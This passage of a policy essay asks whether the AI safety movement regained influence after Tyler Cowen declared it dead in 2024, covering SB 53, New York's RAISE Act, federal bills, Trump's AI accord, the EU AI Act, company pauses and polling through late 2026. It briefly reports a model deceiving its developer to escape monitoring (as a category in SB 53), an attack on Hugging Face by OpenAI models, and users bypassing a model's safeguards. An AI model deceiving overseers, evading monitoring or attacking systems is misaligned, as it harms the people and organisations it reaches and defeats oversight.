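In return, the movement got a law in force, SB 53, with a few ideas that SB 1047 had lacked. The law requires reports on internal use, which matter because a laboratory may run its strongest model for months before the public sees it. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts as a safety incident if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Concern about such deception came almost entirely from safety researchers.

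In one of the first disputes over the law, campaigners accused OpenAI in early 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required by the company's own published framework. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Dispatches that OpenAI was "just testing the law", and her group asked California's attorney general to investigate. OpenAI said it had complied. Whoever is right, the accusation would have had no legal force a few months earlier, because breaking a voluntary safety promise did not by itself violate any state statute.

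SB 53 is also the best evidence that the movement affected policy. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Economic Security California Action comes from the progressive alliance that had put the computing cluster into SB 1047. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its older name, Encode Justice, and the Secure AI Project works on the risks of advanced AI. No disaster forced Newsom to sign SB 53 in September 2025, and no large bloc of voters was demanding transparency reports. The same people had come back with a smaller request, as Wiener had promised they would, despite the doubts in the gloomy LessWrong post.

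### New York follows

The same post had expressed doubt that other states would copy a failed bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier model bill from Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Its first version was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

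New York's rewritten bill dropped the ban on risky releases. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. Before Hochul signed it, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* had presented the two states' approaches as a guide to where American policy on frontier models might go.

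Cowen had expected Congress to fix the problems created by state AI laws, but instead New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's SB 53. A company that complies with SB 53 will have done most of the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act, so state rules on frontier models are less of a patchwork than the industry's complaints suggest. Some free-market writers see this as the worst outcome. In *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complains that California is now making AI policy for the whole country in place of Congress.

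### Consolidation without a law

By 2026 both parties had members who wanted a federal standard, but they disagreed about what to concede in exchange for it. In March the White House proposed one that combined preemption with child protection and relief from rising electricity bills. Voters were complaining to politicians about the last two issues, and their complaints had little to do with catastrophic risk.

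The first serious bipartisan draft also addressed catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page text on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

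Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill limited to frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main parts as uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had similar provisions for most of these, including the audits that SB 53 left out.

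Cowen expected consolidation to protect AI companies from the states, and the bill's sponsors do want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. But if Congress passed the bill, the movement would have national rules about catastrophic risk, written with Republican support. Cowen would then have been right about consolidation but mostly wrong about whom it helped. Congress had not enacted such a standard by early December 2026.

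### Money and the midterms

The industry spent heavily to get a friendlier Congress. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one light national framework in place of state rules, and its first target was Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards.

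The sums show that the industry saw state regulation as a serious threat. They also show how unequal the contest was, and that the safety side relied on one AI company for much of its money. The movement's opponents, who in 2024 had mostly needed to persuade one governor, were now paying to influence elections across the country.

The result is hard to credit to either side's money. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, but Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, perhaps because investors expected stricter rules, though a change of Congress also affects taxes, trade and much else. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trump can still veto one,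 so Congress would have to negotiate it with him.

### Trump changes his tone

The White House had begun to shift before the election. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that encouraged developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure examine advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

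The movement had long asked for testing before release, and the idea had appeared in the Schumer guidance two years earlier. The difference since then was the models' hacking ability, so a new capability is the most likely cause. The process was also not very open. In September, a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

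In July a swarm of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By mid-September Amodei was calling for slower development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing. On 14 September Trump responded that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, contrasted this with Amodei, Altman and Musk's requests for more oversight. Cowen's column did not anticipate that an American president would resist rules that the heads of AI companies were asking for.

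Fifteen days later Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

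AI safety failures explain the accord better than lobbying does. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of such failures so far, and the safety movement had gained no obvious new influence over Trump in those two weeks. The movement's influence was mostly indirect. Amodei's company grew out of the same circles, where people had spent years arguing for outside evaluation, so the idea was already familiar to everyone involved when the president wanted something to announce.

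Trump's tone softened more than his policy did. On 4 October he named the leaders of an AI task force, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, but it must also prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

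On 19 November Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, adds that his Commerce Department had just proposed limiting Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres in five other countries. Cowen's best political argument therefore still described the president well. Trump would restrict AI to hold China back, but he was reluctant to regulate American companies.

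On 3 December the six companies and the task force set the accord's first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance by the same date.

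Two years after opposing a bill that would have required outside audits, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised a Republican president that they would hire auditors. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor never delivered a report.

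## Did other governments, companies and the public bear him out?

After the Paris summit of February 2025, governments outside the United States said little about catastrophic risk for more than a year, then took it up again in the last weeks of 2026. In the meantime diplomats talked about growth, but Europe's binding rules on AI developers came into force.

### From Paris to New Delhi

In June 2025 the G7's leaders met in Canada and issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety", as Kraus points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. By 2025 the leaders were mainly worried that AI would strain power grids and that some people would miss out on the technology.

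Kraus found the same drift elsewhere. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted more risk in doing so. At the Munich Security Conference, nobody tried to replace an expired pledge by AI companies to protect elections. He noted exceptions, such as joint testing by national AI institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, but thought they were getting rarer.

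Trump's return to office explains much of this, but not all. France had proposed bringing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules on them. In the meantime it had gained an AI company worth protecting, Mistral, whose founders included a former French minister. So the retreat had already begun around the time of the Bletchley summit, when official interest in safety looked strongest, which makes Cowen's timing better than the summit declarations suggest.

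India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Britain had founded the summits to discuss catastrophic risk, but that had become one subject among many. More than eighty countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, but its measures were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

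### Europe's binding rules

Unlike a summit declaration, the EU's AI Act is legally binding on companies. European governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day as Cowen's column.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, the developer must normally also test it for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

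The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

The EU did delay other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. These rules regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which is the approach Newsom said he preferred when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU kept to its timetable for the duties on model developers, which are closer to what SB 1047 would have required.

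The safety movement can claim some of the credit, since the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had lobbied for years to bring general-purpose models into the Act. South Korea also has a law, in force since January 2026, that imposes safety duties on the largest models, though its government promised at least a year without fines. Cowen was writing mainly about Washington, so his column can't be faulted for not predicting European or South Korean law. But the American companies he had in mind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all sell in Europe and are now under binding rules on catastrophic risk there.

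### Late 2026: safety returns to diplomacy

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Emmanuel Macron, who had used the February 2025 summit to promote investment, initiated the call. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

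That list is shorter than the one from Seoul in May 2024, when Google and Meta both made safety commitments. The change since February 2025 is in the topics the French government wants to discuss.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can convene governments but can't bind them, and the American position in New Delhi makes such a framework unlikely.

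Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, followed on 30 November with a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

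The signatories in Paris had left loss of control out of their 2025 statement, but a head of government was now building a foreign policy around it. Burnham has moved more slowly at home. In September a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

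Wildeford's warning that the Paris consensus might not last has therefore proved right about what governments say, but none of the three initiatives has yet created a legal duty. They followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, which probably influenced these leaders more than any campaign did.

### The companies

Cowen expected competition to keep the companies moving forward, and mostly it has. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), a weekly round-up dated 19 November, covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

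The companies' statements have changed much more. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called that growth a warning sign for the industry. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial hostile to Amodei, complains that colleagues at OpenAI, xAI and Google had joined his call to slow down.

In a 2026 essay, Amodei explains why his company had asked for so little until then. Safety advocates, Anthropic included, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs. He admits these were not enough, but they "felt like all that was possible". He thinks the evidence of AI's power and risks has since become undeniable, and his main example is what Mythos revealed about cybersecurity.

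Some commentators saw all this as a plot to raise share prices or shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. Cowen had complained that year that top scientists were not publishing models of AI doom. Many researchers evidently took the danger seriously, but the survey does not provide the worked-out model he asked for.

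On 30 November Amodei announced more concrete steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

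The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, then modelled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the announcement does not bind its rivals.

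Cowen's verdict still stands on the demand for a pause. The pause letter asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months, and three and a half years later one laboratory has delayed one training run for at least six weeks. Competition evidently leaves a leading company more room to wait than many people expected, but if the forecasters are roughly right, one company waiting by itself achieves almost nothing. Safety writers made the same point in 2024 when they asked for rules that would cover everyone.

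### The public

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The following month, Our World in Data published a comparison of five surveys titled *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

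Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about the technology, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

How much Americans appear to worry about extinction from AI depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. Our World in Data includes a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

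The surveys are a year apart, and opinion may have changed in that time, but the two results don't really conflict. People asked only about human survival can easily say it concerns them, yet they may rank it last when they have to weigh it against their jobs, their children and their privacy. Ranking questions are a better guide to which issues will decide their votes.

Turnout at protests suggests the same. In March 2026 a San Francisco march against superintelligence, called Stop the AI Race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's count. Turnout was low even though many people disliked AI. An NBC News poll from around the same time found that voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

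The movement is divided over what to do about this. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he doubts a mass movement is wise. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy populist campaign could lose both and abandon existential risk as an issue. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever has organised voters will decide what the law contains.

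The polls are poor evidence that the movement has regained influence. SB 1047 was popular too, and Newsom vetoed it. In July 2023, ten months before Cowen declared the movement dead, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, but Washington still chose faster development. The institute's wording differs from AP-NORC's, so the two polls can't show a trend.

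The polls show that politicians who want to restrain AI have little to fear from voters. They don't measure what persuaded people, but job losses, electricity bills and the AI companies' own warnings probably did more to persuade them than safety campaigners did.

### What Cowen has said since

Cowen's picture of Washington's approach to AI has become more complicated in 2026. In March, Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) ran an extract from his column on a public quarrel between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. He argued that the United States already had a kind of "off the books" regulation. The companies keep national security officials informed, and they try to release fairly safe products because alarmed officials could go to the president and Congress. He thought this had worked relatively well but could not last forever.

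He added that an AI law passed in 2024 would now be badly out of date, since few outsiders worried about autonomous AI agents then. SB 1047 fits his argument poorly, because it already covered models acting with little human oversight.

He also names a danger that was not in the 2024 column. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He wants to combine technological acceleration with some of the anti-war left's suspicion of the American state. This is an argument for precaution against governments, and he explicitly ranks the risk from AI companies lower.

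Three months later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, a version of Mythos, to American citizens, because officials believed users had partly bypassed its limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic denied this, but the only practical way to comply was to withdraw the model. Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote that "a new line has been crossed" and that such a move could cripple AI progress around the world. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Dean Ball, by then a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal and "highly improvised licensing regime".

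In May 2024 Cowen had expected lawmakers to live with the risks of American AI. In this case, an administration devoted to American dominance had forced an American model off the market. The order relied on export powers rather than a law on frontier models, so the safety movement was hardly responsible for it. Later that summer, after the order, Cowen answered that not much could stop or significantly slow AI. That answer is hard to reconcile with his view from June, unless he had decided that such orders would be rare or short-lived. By November, Anthropic was releasing a successor, Fable 5.2.

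Cowen also signed a 2026 statement by economists, along with Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. According to the Cato Institute's summary, it says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both great riches and large-scale job losses, and that policymakers must act now to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions". The guardrails are meant to steer AI towards complementing workers and benefiting society. Someone could sign the statement and still think the extinction argument is wrong.

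He still seems to think so. In September he challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use, a new form of his 2024 stock market argument. Yglesias (2026), a policy writer, replied that the safety people he knew had given him mostly bullish advice, such as buying Nvidia, and that it had paid off well.

In his latest known statement on regulation, a post of 22 October 2026, Cowen argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, because much of the American economy ends up overregulated and the rules will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes notes that he gave no data and did not define how much oversight would be too much.

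Cowen does not appear to have withdrawn his May 2024 verdict that the movement is dead, or to have explicitly repeated it, but he has qualified the forecast behind it. In 2024 he expected Congress to replace the state bills with something "not too onerous". By October 2026 he expected too much regulation eventually and hoped it would come late.
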